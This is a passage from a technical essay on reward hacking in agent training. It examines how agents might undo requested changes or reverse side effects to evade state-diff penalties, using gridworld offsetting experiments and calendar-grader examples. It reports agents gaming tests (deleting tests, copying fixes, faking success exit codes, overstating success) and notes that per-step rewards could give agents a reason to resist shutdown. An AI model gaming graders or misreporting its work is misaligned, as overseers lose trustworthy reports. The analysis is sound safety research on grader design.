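The other reading is that the model evaded a policy whose purpose it could have worked out. In the system card, Anthropic says the upgrade route reached an outcome the policy was designed to prevent, and describes this as a gap between the letter and the spirit of the instructions. Even the launch post concedes that in other contexts this could count as *reward hacking*, which means earning a high reward in a way the designers didn't intend. The customer presumably agreed to the upgrade, since they had to pay for it, but the agent was also working for the airline, which had said it didn't want these tickets changed.

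The downgrade matters a lot in choosing between these readings. Suppose basic economy costs $100 and economy costs $150. A customer who upgrades, changes flights and stays in economy has paid $50 for the right to make changes, which the airline sells, so this looks like a clever use of the rules. If the agent then downgrades the ticket and the airline refunds the $50, the customer has gotten that flexibility for free, which defeats the purpose of having two fares.

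Opus 4.5 complied once clearer wording stated the policy's purpose, which suggests that it wasn't trying to get around the airline whatever it was told. But this doesn't show that the original wording was unclear to the model, which may have understood the purpose and treated only the written rule as binding.

### Whether agents have learned to do this

As of autumn 2026, no one seems to have published a demonstration of an agent that learned through training to cause a side effect and then reverse it to pass a state comparison. This exploit is a prediction based on how the reward works.

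Developers do report other kinds of reward hacking during training, mostly on coding tasks, but none of the following examples depends on restoring an earlier state. In *Maco-RL*, the models mainly looked up existing solutions. One retrieved the fix for its task from the project's version history, and another copied a finished implementation from a build folder. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes a model that downloaded the latest version of a plotting library to read the corrected code. Its developers then had a separate "hack agent" search their training environments for weaknesses. The agent found many exploits that they had not seen in training, and they repeated the process until it could find no more. *Coding or Cheating?* describes other known tricks, such as deleting tests and exiting early with a success code.

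In a broader study, Thaman tested 13 models on multi-step tasks and sorted their exploits into six categories, including reading leaked answers, tampering with the evaluation and skipping required steps. None of the six covers undoing a side effect before grading. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, surveys cases up to September 2026, from rigged tests to cyberattacks on other organisations. It doesn't include a cleanup exploit against a state diff either. It does relay a finding by the research group Transluce that coding agents in real user sessions sometimes overstate their success or weaken the review of their work.

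This absence is weaker evidence than it looks. In most of the coding environments above, the reward depends on whether tests pass. Leaving stray files behind usually doesn't lower the reward, so an agent has no reason to clean them up to avoid a penalty. The prediction concerns environments that penalize leftover changes, such as the simulated offices and calendars described earlier, and published accounts of reward hacking in training cover those much less.

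Searches for reward hacking may also target the wrong behavior. *Coding or Cheating?* defines reward hacking as earning a high reward without completing the intended task. An agent that uses a cleanup exploit may well complete the task, as the calendar assistant did, so a search for undeserved passes would miss it. Final-state checks miss it too, and *EvoUndo* (2026), a study of how agents recover from changes to their own software, acknowledges this limit in its own checks. Thaman's logs would contain the evidence, but the rules for reading them flag only known kinds of exploit, and Thaman warns that they may miss new ones.

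The prediction has some indirect support. Thaman compared two DeepSeek models with the same base but different later training. The one trained mainly by reinforcement learning exploited the tasks in 13.9% of runs, against 0.6% for the other. Since the two differ in their whole later training, the comparison doesn't isolate reinforcement learning as the cause. Thaman also found more exploits on harder versions of the tasks, where a successful honest run took a median of 23 tool calls instead of 12. Opus 4.5 went from 0% to 1.2%, a rise too small to mean much alone, but none of the 13 models had a lower rate on the harder versions. If the same holds for cleanup exploits, agents should have the most incentive to use them on long tasks, where a shortcut saves the most work. Long tasks also give the agent more to restore and more chances to make a mistake.

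Agents already delete their scripts and revert their edits routinely, so cleanup alone would not show that an agent is exploiting the end-of-episode comparison. A convincing test would be to train two copies of the same agent on the same tasks, penalize only one for leftover changes, and count side effects and reversals in the logs. If the penalty leads to the exploit, the penalized copy should reverse more of its side effects without causing fewer of them. If the penalized copy causes fewer side effects, the penalty is working as intended.

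## Offsetting in research on impact measures

The cleanup exploit is still only a prediction, but researchers have demonstrated the opposite failure in a toy world, where an agent reverses the change that earned its reward. The demonstration comes from research on impact measures, which began with worries about systems far more powerful than an office assistant. Designers can't list every kind of harm such a system might cause, so these researchers tried to penalize all large changes.

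An *impact measure* is a general penalty for deviating from a baseline state, whatever the task happens to be. The agent's reward at step $t$ is

$$r_t - \beta \, d(s_t; s'_t)$$

where $r_t$ is the task reward, $s_t$ is the actual state, $s'_t$ is the baseline state at that moment, and $d$ measures the deviation. The factor $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty, as $\lambda$ did for end-of-episode comparison. The semicolon is a reminder that $d$ may depend on direction, since breaking a vase is easier than mending one.

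The agent incurs this penalty at every step, so it is still penalized for a side effect that it later undoes. Suppose an agent deletes five records, leaves them deleted for four steps, and then restores them. At $\beta = 0.1$ its penalty is 0.5 for each of the four steps, or 2 in total, whereas a single comparison at the end would give a penalty of zero. But by restoring the records, the agent still avoids the penalty for all the remaining steps. The same is true if the change it reverses is the one the user asked for.

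### What to compare the world with

The simplest choice for $s'_t$ is the *starting-state baseline*, the state in which the agent began. It comes from work on safe exploration, where researchers wanted a learning agent to always be able to return to where it started. The baseline discourages changes the agent can't reverse, and the designer only needs a record of the first state to use it.

Comparing the final state with the starting state works badly when the world changes by itself. *Measuring and avoiding side effects using relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a person eating sushi near the agent. Once the sushi is eaten, the starting state can't be restored, so the agent can avoid a penalty by taking the person's food away.

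The *inaction baseline* is meant to fix this by separating the agent's effects from everything else that happens. It is the state the environment would now be in if the agent had done nothing since the start of the episode. The person eats the sushi in the baseline too, so the agent has no reason to interfere. The drawback is that this state has to be worked out, usually by simulating the environment.

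Inaction can also be a poor baseline. Krakovna and colleagues point out that if an agent driving a car did nothing, the car would crash. Measured against that crash, spilling coffee on the seats doesn't count as a deviation, so the agent receives no penalty for it.

### Penalizing an AI for succeeding

Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, proposed an early version of the inaction baseline. Their AI maximizes

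$$U = u - \mu R$$

where $u$ is its ordinary goal, $R$ is the penalty for impact, and $\mu$ sets the balance. The comparison is with a world in which nobody ever managed to turn the AI on. To give that world a definite probability, they imagine the "on" signal travelling down a wire through an unstable gas that has a tiny chance of blocking it. Call the signal's arrival $X$. The AI has a low impact if the world given $X$ is likely to look much like the world given $\neg X$.

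One of their definitions describes the world by a vector $V_w$ of millions or even billions of unrelated variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. The penalty is the largest difference the AI makes to the probability of any combination of values:

$$R = \max_w \left| P(V_w \mid X) - P(V_w \mid \neg X) \right|$$

This formula doesn't distinguish good differences from bad ones. If the AI cures a patient, the patient's recovery counts as a difference from the world without the AI. Armstrong and Levinstein recognize the difficulty underlying offsetting, though they don't use that word or describe an AI that undoes its own work. They want a low *negative* impact but have no way to define in advance which impacts are negative.

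They also doubt that tuning $\mu$ would solve it. A designer could start with a penalty so high that the AI does nothing and lower it until the AI becomes useful. But a million small reductions might change nothing, and the next one might take the AI straight past useful behaviour to something dangerous.

They prefer to exclude the wanted effect from the comparison. If the AI's job is to send a message, the designer can arrange for a random generator to send one when the AI is off, and then compare only worlds in which the same message went out. The penalty then doesn't apply to the content of the message, so it gives no protection against a dangerous one.

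A variant instead exempts a chosen result from the penalty. Suppose the users want stock tips, and agree to announce that the advice was good if their fortune grows tenfold within a year. The penalty then compares only worlds in which they make the announcement. A lucky random tip could have made them just as rich, so the penalty ignores their wealth, but it would still count the AI taking over the stock exchange.

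Arbital's *Low impact*, an undated reference article created by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, describes offsetting by name. In its example, someone tells a powerful AI to cure cancer with as little impact as possible. The AI treats the world's annual death rate as one of the quantities it should leave unchanged, so after curing cancer, it kills enough people to bring the rate back to normal. The article calls these killings "bad offsetting actions" because they prevent the plan's intended consequences.

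Arbital rejects exempting everything that follows from completing the task, because that would also exempt harmful side effects. In its second example, an AI paints every car pink using self-replicating nanomachines, and the exemption would cover both the owners' surprise and the spread of the machines. A narrower exemption might cover only the consequences that most ways of doing the task would have, which include the owners' surprise but not the spread of the machines. But this would let an AI that shuts down a nuclear plant release the typical amount of radioactivity, when it should release as little as it can.

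Telling acceptable consequences from unacceptable ones seems to require knowing what people value, which researchers had hoped impact measures would make unnecessary. A reader commenting on the LessWrong copy of *Low impact* suggests that an agent could learn to predict which changes a person would call problematic. The author replies that such predictions might fail in unexpected ways once the agent has new options.

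As a more modest fallback, the article proposes that when a task has only a few wanted consequences, people list them and have the AI minimize everything else. This would be hard to do well for curing cancer, but it is routine for a simulated calendar, because a gold database is such a list.

### The vase on the conveyor belt

Krakovna and colleagues built an environment in which offsetting can be observed directly. It is a *gridworld*, a small board where the agent moves one cell at a time. A conveyor belt carries a vase one cell to the right after each of the agent's actions, and if the vase reaches the end of the belt, it falls off and breaks. The agent earns a reward of 50 for pushing the vase off the belt to safety, which it does by stepping into the vase's cell. Moving carries no penalty, and every episode lasts 20 steps. The researchers also record a safety score that the agent never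 sees, which is 50 if the vase survives and 0 if it breaks.

With the inaction baseline and a simple distance between states, an episode can go like this:

1. The agent pushes the vase off the belt and collects its 50. In the baseline, where the agent does nothing, the vase is still moving along the belt.
2. The baseline vase reaches the end and breaks. The real vase is intact, so the agent pays a penalty for the difference at every step.
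3. The agent pushes the vase back onto the belt.
4. The vase falls off and breaks. The real vase now matches the baseline vase, the penalty for it stops, and the agent keeps the 50.

An invented example shows why changing $\beta$ doesn't help. Let the deviation be 1 when the real vase differs from the baseline vase and 0 otherwise. Suppose the vase differs for all 20 steps if the agent saves it for good, and for 6 steps if the agent puts it back.

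| Plan | Task reward | Steps with a penalty | Total at β = 1 | Total at β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the vase on the belt | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Take it off and leave it off | 50 | 20 | 30 | −150 |
| Take it off and put it back | 50 | 6 | 44 | −10 |

Putting the vase back beats leaving it off for every positive $\beta$, because both plans earn the same 50 and one has fewer steps with a penalty. When $\beta$ exceeds $50/6$, or about 8.3, the agent does best by never touching the vase. The vase breaks in both cases, so no weight on this penalty makes the rescue worthwhile. (The 50 is a one-off payment for taking the vase off. An agent that earned its reward for the vase being safe at the end would face a different choice.)

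### What the agents did

In the 2018 experiment, the agents used tabular Q-learning. The researchers calculated the penalties with complete knowledge of the environment, which is possible on a board this small. They compared three ways to measure deviation. The distance penalty adds up the differences in the positions of the agent and the object. The reset penalty measures how hard it is to get back to the starting state. The third, relative reachability, was the researchers' own proposal. In its simplest form, it counts the states the agent could have reached from the baseline but no longer can.

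They also used two other environments. Sushi has the same belt, but it carries a person's meal, and the agent should leave it alone. In Box, the agent has to push a box out of its way, and the shortest route traps the box in a corner for good. The results, averaged over five runs, were:

| Deviation measure | Baseline | Box | Vase | Sushi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative reachability | Inaction | Safe | Safe | Safe |
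| Relative reachability | Starting state | Safe | Safe | Unsafe |
| Distance | Inaction | Unsafe | Unsafe | Safe |
| Distance | Starting state | Unsafe | Safe | Unsafe |
| Reset | Starting state | Unsafe | Safe | Unsafe |

The agent with the distance penalty and the inaction baseline behaved as expected from the invented numbers. It took the vase off the belt and put it back when $\beta$ was below a certain value, and left the vase alone when $\beta$ was higher. Its safety score was 0 in both cases. It behaved the same way when the distance counted only the vase's position.

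Every penalty with the starting-state baseline, the cruder one, passed the Vase test. The vase was intact at the start, so breaking it deviates from the baseline and saving it barely does, which happens to match what the designers wanted. In Sushi, the same agents took the food off the belt, again preserving an object that was intact at the start. Apart from how the researchers scored them, the two environments differ only in that the agent earns 50 for removing the vase and nothing for removing the sushi. Passing the Vase test therefore shows that the agent doesn't offset, but not that the baseline is good.

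Relative reachability passed with the inaction baseline for another reason. An agent that has saved the vase could still put it back and let it break, so it can still reach every state that is reachable from the baseline. Its penalty is therefore zero, and it would gain nothing by putting the vase back.

That zero also means the agent has no reason to undo a reversible mistake. In a small fraction of Sushi episodes, the agent accidentally pushed the sushi off the belt and had no incentive to return it, because returning it was still possible.

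### "No offsetting" as a requirement

In 2018 Krakovna and colleagues called the agent's behaviour with the vase "overcompensation". Later that year Alex Turner included "no offsetting" in a list of properties that a good impact measure should have, using the vase as his example. He required that a measure not reward an agent for making the world more like it was, or more like it would have been. Turner no longer endorses the list as a way to grade impact measures, but later work uses the term "offsetting".

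Read literally, Turner's wording also rules out useful repairs, such as recreating a meeting that an assistant deleted by mistake.

Turner also distinguished offsetting after the fact from offsetting arranged in advance. The agent with the vase offsets after the fact, because it saves the vase and then acts again to break it. It could instead build a machine that, at the press of a button, saves the vase and then returns it to the belt. The agent would collect its reward and wouldn't need to act again, because the machine would do the offsetting.

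A calendar assistant could do something similar without building anything, by setting up a rule that moves a meeting to Thursday now and back to Tuesday at midnight. A check on the assistant's actions would show a new rule but no call that moves the meeting back, so detecting the reversal would require working out what the rule will do.

Turner saw no clean way to forbid such arrangements, because many good plans also consist of setting something up and letting it run, like building a self-driving car to take someone to work. He was also unsure whether some cases count as offsetting, such as a cancer cure that kills the patient when they would have died anyway.

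### The larger experiment of 2019

In the first version of the Vase experiment, Krakovna and colleagues tested relative reachability only in a form that ignores how long it takes to reach a state. They warned that a *discounted* form, which counts slower routes as worse, might lead to offsetting if the discounting was steep and the episodes were long.

They tested this in a 2019 revision of the paper, again with tabular Q-learning and 20-step episodes, but with 20 random seeds. The revision compares the starting-state baseline, the inaction baseline, and the stepwise inaction baseline, which asks what would have happened had the agent skipped only its last action. The researchers combined these with three deviation measures:

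- *Unreachability* is how hard it is to get from the current state to the baseline state.
- *Relative reachability* is how much harder it has become, over all states, to reach them from the current state than from the baseline.
- *Attainable utility* is how much the agent's ability to achieve a range of other goals differs between the current state and the baseline.

With the inaction baseline, discounted unreachability and discounted relative reachability both scored 0 on the Vase test. The agents took their reward and then let the vase break.

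Even a simple case can give the agent a reason to offset. In a deterministic environment, if reaching the baseline state takes $N$ steps, discounted unreachability is $1 - \gamma^N$. Suppose the vase has already broken in the baseline, the agent would need five steps to break the real one, and 15 steps remain. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\beta = 1$, the penalty for leaving the vase intact is about 0.049 per step, or 0.74 in total. If the agent goes straight to break the vase, the penalty shrinks with each step and totals about 0.10.

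The difference of 0.64 determines the agent's choice, even though it is much smaller than the reward of 50, because the agent has already collected the 50 and there is no penalty for moving. A smaller $\beta$ would shrink both penalties in proportion, so the agent would still do better by breaking the vase.

Without discounting, $\gamma$ is 1 and both penalties are zero. An agent that could still break the vase therefore incurred no penalty for keeping it safe, which is why the undiscounted versions avoided offsetting if they counted only losses.

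Offsetting also depends on whether the measure counts only losses. Relative reachability and attainable utility can each be *truncated*, counting only reductions in what the agent can reach or achieve, or absolute, counting increases as well. The absolute versions led to offsetting under the inaction baseline. An agent that has saved the vase can keep it or break it, so it has more options than in the baseline, where the vase is broken and can't be restored. An absolute measure counts these extra options as a deviation, which the agent can remove by breaking the vase.

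The results table has a question mark instead of a clear verdict for one combination, truncated attainable utility with discounting under the inaction baseline. With the stepwise baseline, every measure passed the Vase test.

Dropping the discount would be an awkward fix for an office assistant. The assistant would receive no penalty for moving a meeting from Tuesday to Thursday, because it could move the meeting back, so it would have no reason to offset the change. But if it deleted a colleague's meeting, it would also receive no penalty for leaving the meeting deleted, provided it could still create an identical one and the simulated state left out the cancellation emails.

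*Low impact agency (2023)*, a review of the field, describes offsetting as a problem of the inaction baseline and notes that reversing a change may itself do harm. For example, moving a meeting to Thursday and back could send the guests two rounds of notices. The review also warns against relying too much on simplified settings, since the aim is a method that works in the real world "with all its complications". That warning applies to the Vase results, which come from a very small world where the researchers could compute every baseline exactly.

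### A version for language models

The Vase environment uses the same framework as *AI Safety Gridworlds*, a set of small test environments that DeepMind researchers released in 2017. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) turned the nine original environments into text so that language models could play them. Their version includes neither the vase nor the conveyor belt, and it doesn't test offsetting.

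Its only test of side effects is Sokoban, the box-pushing puzzle that Krakovna and colleagues call Box. Offsetting of the kind in the Vase test can't arise there because nothing changes unless the agent changes it, so the starting-state and inaction baselines are identical. The models also received no impact penalty that they could have reduced by undoing changes.

The Sokoban results provide some evidence about side effects. Çağatan and Zhao ran four models from 2025 for 100 episodes each, showing them the board and the available moves but not the goal. The average reward the models saw was 6.4 to 9.5 points higher than the hidden safety score. In the version that Krakovna and colleagues describe, trapping the box in a corner lowers the safety score by 10 points. If the text version uses the same deduction and no others, the models trapped the box in roughly 64% to 95% of episodes, although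 Çağatan and Zhao don't treat the gap as large. The later reinforcement-learning experiments covered four of the nine environments but not Sokoban, so they don't show whether training makes models trap the box more or less often.

Another environment, Boat Race, is closer to the subject of undoing. The agent is supposed to complete laps of a small track, and it earns a reward for entering certain tiles in the right direction. Without any training on the task, GPT-5-mini repeatedly stepped onto one of these tiles and back off. Smaller Qwen models, with 7 and 14 billion parameters, learned the same loop through reinforcement learning. They reached a visible reward of about 22, while their hidden score, which reflects completed laps, ended near 0 out of about 50. The 14-billion-parameter runs stopped before training fully converged.

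This resembles the simulated bicycle that rode in circles, and it shows that language models can learn to undo their own moves when doing so increases their reward. But the agent in Boat Race steps back to collect the same reward again, whereas in offsetting, the agent with the vase reverses its work to stop incurring a penalty.

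## When undoing the requested change pays

A tool-using agent graded on a state diff can face the same incentive as the agent with the vase, which had already collected its reward and could only gain by reversing its work. Whether this happens depends on how the grader combines the task reward with the penalty.

### A state diff as an impact penalty

In many agent sandboxes, nothing changes unless the agent acts, so the inaction baseline is always the starting state. A state diff against the starting calendar is therefore an impact penalty with the inaction baseline, except that the agent incurs it once at the end instead of at every step.

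The starting-state baseline prevented offsetting in the Vase environment because the vase began intact and was supposed to stay that way. Office users usually want something changed, and the same baseline counts that change as a deviation. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, note that penalizing change makes sense because people have usually already arranged their surroundings to suit themselves. A user who asks for a meeting to be moved is pointing out an arrangement that doesn't suit them.

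The two baselines differ if anything besides the agent writes to the database. If a simulated colleague adds a meeting halfway through, a diff against the starting state counts that meeting against the agent, so the agent could gain by deleting it. A designer could avoid this by running the sandbox a second time without the agent and comparing the two final states.

A similar one-off comparison came up in the discussion of an Alignment Forum post on baselines, which Flo summarised for the *Alignment Newsletter*. The post's author suggested picking a random number of steps $N$, simulating the agent and the inaction policy for $N$ steps each, and comparing the resulting states.

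Applying the penalty only once makes offsetting harder to deter. In the invented vase example, an agent that put the vase back was still penalized for six steps of deviation, so a weight above 8.3 made it leave the vase alone. With a single penalty at the end, the agent can undo its change at the last moment and avoid the penalty at any weight. A random $N$ would make waiting risky, but the agent could still undo the change as soon as it had collected its reward.

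### The condition

Suppose the agent has made the requested change and could now reverse it. Let $p$ be the penalty it would avoid, $u$ the cost of undoing the change, and $f$ the task reward it would forfeit. Undoing pays when

$$p > u + f$$

The agent with the vase had already collected its 50 and could move for free, so $u$ and $f$ were both zero and any positive $p$ was enough to make undoing the change worthwhile. This fits the experiments in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018), the retitled revision of the vase paper.

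The condition only compares undoing the change with leaving it in place. An agent that plans ahead can also ignore the request and get a return of zero. Making the change and then undoing it is the best plan only if its return is also above zero, which requires the agent to keep some of its task reward after undoing the change.

In the calendar example, the user wants a meeting with twelve attendees moved from Tuesday to Thursday. Suppose the move adds 1.0 to the agent's return, each altered record subtracts 0.025, for a total penalty of 0.3, and the extra call to move the meeting back subtracts 0.02. The table shows the agent's return under four invented graders. The last uses the original weight of 0.1 per record.

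| Grader | Leave the meeting on Thursday | Undo the change | Ignore the request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks all twelve records at the end | 0.70 | −0.02 | 0 |
| Pays 1.0 as soon as the meeting moves | 0.70 | 0.98 | 0 |
| Checks only the organiser's record at the end | 0.70 | 0.955 | 0 |
| Checks all twelve at the end, with a penalty of 1.2 | −0.20 | −0.02 | 0 |

### Graders that take the reward back

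With a full check at the end, an agent that moves the meeting back loses the whole 1.0 to save 0.3. Most of the benchmarks described earlier work this way. In *Δτ-Bench*, for example, if the agent undoes a required change, that change no longer appears in its diff and the task fails. *AgentSkiller* (2026), a method for synthesising training tasks for agents, also requires the agent's diff to include every change in the reference diff.

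*AgentSkiller* also compares the agent's calls with a reference sequence, allowing extra calls that don't harm the state. Comparing calls alone couldn't replace the state diff, because the log would still contain the requested move even if the agent had later reversed it.

A grader can also remove the incentive by setting $p$ to zero for requested changes, as *ComplexMCP* does. Comparing the final state with a gold database has a similar effect, because the reference includes the meeting's new time. The risk is greatest when the grader penalizes any difference from the starting state.

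The agent also needs a way to undo its changes, which the environment of Hsu and Lu doesn't offer.

### A reward paid at a milestone

Giving the reward as soon as the meeting moves creates the same incentive as in the Vase environment. The agent gets 0.98 for moving the meeting and then moving it back, but only 0.70 for leaving it on Thursday. Undoing the move earns more reward once the penalty per record exceeds about 0.0017, and raising the penalty further doesn't remove the incentive. A designer watching the training curve would see the reward rise and the state diff shrink to zero, and both would look like progress.

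Designers have a good reason to reward intermediate progress, because a single reward at the end of a long episode gives little information about which steps helped. To train agents that operate phone apps, *Adaptive Milestone Reward for GUI Agents* (2026) matches an agent's steps against a set of milestones, marks the step where the agent reaches each one, and uses these marks to calculate the reward. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, warns that the agent may exploit each extra reward component.

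*ToolSandbox* (Lu, Holleis and colleagues, 2024) tests agents using milestones. In one task, the user wants to send a text message while the phone's cellular service is off. The milestones require the agent to switch the service on, look up the contact, and send the message, which must then appear in the database. The grader scores how closely each turn matches each milestone, from 0 to 1. It then matches turns to milestones in the way that gives the highest average score while respecting the required order.

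Because the best match can come from any turn, an agent could probably reach a milestone, undo it later, and keep the credit. If the task were to add a reminder, an agent that added it and then deleted it would still have a turn in which the reminder existed. A designer could prevent this with what Lu and colleagues call a *minefield*, a forbidden event that sets the whole score to zero. But the scoring they describe has no penalty for distance from the starting state, so $p$ is zero and the agent gains nothing by deleting the reminder.

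The danger comes from adding a general side-effect penalty to a milestone reward. One remedy is to reward the milestone through a potential, which is 1 while the meeting is on Thursday and 0 otherwise. Ignoring discounting, the agent earns 1 when it moves the meeting and loses 1 when it moves it back, so making and undoing the change now gives a total return of −0.02. The same cancellation made signed rewards useless for deterring the cleanup exploit, but it helps here as long as the designer doesn't reset the potential to zero when the episode ends.

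### A check that omits what the user wanted

In the third row of the table, the grader checks the task at the end but checks only the organiser's record. If the calendar allows the agent to edit each attendee's copy separately, the agent can move the other eleven copies back to Tuesday, so only the organiser turns up on Thursday. The agent receives the full task reward minus 0.025 for the organiser's record and 0.02 for the undo, which leaves 0.955.

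Lindner and colleagues attribute undesirable offsetting in general to rewards that leave out some of a task's consequences. Designers usually reward a sign that the task is complete, such as the vase being off the belt. The consequences are often the reason for doing the task, but except in simple tasks, nobody can assign a reward to each one. Those left out get a reward of zero, and the impact penalty gives the agent a reason to undo them.

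If the agent can edit the copies separately, changing only the organiser's record from the start is a better plan than offsetting, and it earns 0.975. The undo would appear mainly when the calendar's tool moves all twelve copies in one call. A test that looked only for reversals would therefore miss this simpler version of the problem.

A careful designer can check many of these consequences. For shop returns and delivery problems, *One Success Isn't Reliability* checks the order, the refund or replacement, and the state of the support ticket, and counts a missing compensation record as an error.

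### A penalty larger than the task reward

At 0.1 per record, the penalty for moving the meeting is 1.2, so an agent that has already moved it loses less by moving it back. But an agent that has learned this would not move the meeting in the first place, since ignoring the request gives a return of zero.

Undoing the move would make sense only if the agent discovered the penalty too late, for example because the calendar showed the number of changed records only after the move. At 0.025 per record, an undo could then make sense for meetings with 41 or more attendees. The agent could also check the guest list first and refuse to move the meeting. A designer would probably notice an agent that refuses to move large meetings sooner than one that moves them and quietly moves them back.

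### Rewarding every state in which the task is complete

In *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) proposed a general solution in which the task reward identifies the effects an agent shouldn't undo. They wanted to keep the inaction baseline because undoing is sometimes useful, for example when an agent closes a door it had to open. In their view, undoing an effect is undesirable only when that effect is part of the task's objective. Designers already have to specify what an agent should do, so this solution doesn't require them to list everything it shouldn't do, which would be unreasonable to expect.

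They therefore suggest rewarding the agent in every state where the task is complete, instead of only once, when the agent completes it. In the Vase environment, the agent would receive 1 in each state where the vase is intact and 0 in every other state. If it put the vase back on the belt, the vase would break and the agent would lose all the rewards it could have received afterward.

Krakovna and colleagues say that this would remove the incentive to offset, but the sizes of the reward and the penalty matter too. Suppose the agent earns $w$ per step while the task is complete and pays a penalty of $q$ per step for the change. Over many steps, the agent does better by leaving the change in place only if $w$ is larger than $q$. The paper doesn't test the proposal, since none of its experiments rewards an agent for rescuing a vase.

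The paper gives its exact agents the highest weight on the side-effect term that still lets them earn the full task reward, which would probably keep $q$ small enough. The same method would fail badly with a milestone reward and a single comparison at the end, because an agent that undoes its work still earns the full task reward at every weight.

When an episode is graded only at the end, rewarding every state in which the task is complete just means checking whether it is complete in the final state. Graders with a gold database already do this. For them, the proposal simply recommends including every consequence the user wanted in that database and making the task reward larger than any penalty on those consequences.

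The Alignment Forum post that Flo summarised made the same proposal and added a fallback for rewards that the designer can't change, which is to restart the inaction baseline from the current state whenever the agent receives a task reward. In the calendar example, the baseline after the milestone would have the meeting on Thursday, so moving the meeting back would create twelve deviations. The agent would keep the full 1.0 if it left the meeting on Thursday, but would get $1 - 0.3 - 0.02 = 0.68$ if it moved the meeting back.

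If the states are compared only once, at the end, though, restarting the baseline would also remove the penalty for any side effect the agent caused before the milestone. To prevent this, the designer could also penalize the diff at each restart. The agent would then get 0.70 for leaving the meeting on Thursday and 0.38 for moving it back. The post assumes that task rewards are sparse. With many small milestones, the baseline would restart too often for this to work well.

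### Three objections

Lindner and colleagues raise three objections to rewarding states in which the task is complete. One is that such a state can still contain harmful side effects, and a reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also make the agent ignore those effects.

This applies fully to short graded episodes. With a penalty of 0.025 per altered record, moving the meeting leaves the agent with 0.70, so it could alter 28 more records before its reward fell to zero. If the agent can only get a room on Thursday by deleting a colleague's meeting with five attendees, it still earns 0.575.

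Raising the penalty to 0.07 per record would deter that deletion, since the agent would have only 0.16 left after the move and the deletion would subtract 0.35. But no single penalty per record suits both small and large requests. If the requested meeting has only two attendees, the agent could make twelve stray changes and still have a positive total. If it has twenty, the agent would refuse the request because the penalty would be 1.4.

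The designer can avoid this conflict by penalizing only changes the user didn't request. The penalty could then be 0.25 per record, enough to deter the deletion without discouraging the move. This assumes the grader can tell which changes the user requested, which is hard even for people. In *Task Success Is Not Enough*, three annotators reached no clear majority on 28 of 106 proposed writes.

Lindner and colleagues also object that many tasks have no distinct state of completion, because the agent collects rewards at various points along the way. Most benchmark tasks for office agents avoid this problem because their designers chose tasks with a final state that a program can check. But *One Success Isn't Reliability* adds a written rubric to 30 of its 507 cases because the database alone can't show whether the agent's final response was right. A user might also ask for notifications to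 be turned off during a presentation and back on afterwards. The correct final state is then the same as the starting state, so an agent that did nothing would pass.

The remaining objection from Lindner and colleagues is that continued rewards give an agent a reason to resist being shut down. This mostly doesn't apply if the grader gives a single reward at the end, because the agent gets nothing more by staying active. It would apply more mildly if the agent got a reward at every step. At 0.05 per step, an agent that finished early could get another 0.5 by prolonging the conversation for ten steps. In Hsu and Lu's environment, an episode ends only on a separate termination signal, so such an agent would have a reason to delay that signal. The objection is more serious for an assistant that keeps running for months, which is closer to what Lindner and colleagues had in mind.

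Lindner and colleagues conclude that offsetting needs a new baseline, and suggest using a causal graph, a map of which events cause which others. When a task has a goal state, the baseline would stop the agent from interfering with the effects of reaching it, but would let the agent undo anything else. This might be easier in a simulated calendar than in the real world, because the simulator's code determines which records change when a meeting moves. But the graph could include effects the user didn't want. If moving a meeting automatically notified outside guests, those notices would also be effects of reaching the goal, yet *Task Success Is Not Enough* counts unsolicited rescheduling invitations as collateral damage.

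### Whether tool-using agents do this

No one seems to have published a case of a tool-using agent undoing a requested change to avoid a penalty. Agents may not have had much opportunity to learn this behavior, because no published training environment seems to combine a milestone reward with a penalty for differences from the starting state.

Coding agents sometimes destroy their own correct work. In *Coherence Collapse*, Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied 16,758 runs in which agents tried to fix problems in software projects. They examined 914 runs in which the agent edited mostly the right functions but submitted a wrong fix. In 97 of these, the agent made an edit that shared more than half of its tokens with the reference fix, but later overwrote or corrupted that edit.

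In five runs, the earlier edit was identical to the reference fix. Kim and colleagues resubmitted those edits, and all passed the full test suite. Saving each edit at a checkpoint would therefore have let these runs pass.

The incentives here differ from those behind offsetting, though the two look alike in a log. The benchmark tests only the submitted fix and doesn't penalize distance from the original code, so overwriting a correct fix lost the agent its task reward and avoided no penalty. Kim and colleagues attribute these runs to a loss of coherence. Better evidence of offsetting would be reversals that cluster after the agent has collected its reward and become more common when the designer introduces such a penalty.

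## Comparing with inaction at every step

The remedies in the previous section mostly change how an agent earns its task reward. A designer can also keep the reward and choose a baseline so that undoing earlier changes never brings the agent closer to it. The *stepwise inaction baseline* is the state the environment would be in if the agent had done nothing instead of its last action. Lindner and colleagues credit the idea to Turner, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Prasad Tadepalli. It is the baseline that passed the Vase test with every measure.

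Let $I(s)$ be the state that follows $s$ if the agent does nothing for one step. The ordinary inaction baseline applies $I$ to the starting state $t$ times. The stepwise version applies it once, to the state the agent was just in:

$$s'_t = I(s_{t-1})$$

The total penalty over an episode is then

$$\beta \sum_{t=1}^{T} d\big(s_t; \, I(s_{t-1})\big)$$

Suppose the calendar assistant moves the meeting with twelve attendees from Tuesday to Thursday. If it had done nothing in that step, the meeting would still be on Tuesday, so it is penalized for twelve altered records. At the next step, the baseline already has the meeting on Thursday. The assistant receives no further penalty for leaving it there, but moving it back would be a new deviation of twelve records. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* explains that the agent is penalized for each transition once, at the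 same time as it receives any reward for it, so it gains nothing by offsetting.

In the condition $p > u + f$ from the previous section, $p$ is the penalty an agent avoids by undoing the requested change. With the stepwise baseline, undoing the change adds a penalty, so $p$ is negative. With a penalty of 0.025 per record, an assistant that gets 1.0 as soon as the meeting moves ends up with 0.70 if it leaves the meeting on Thursday and 0.38 if it undoes the move.

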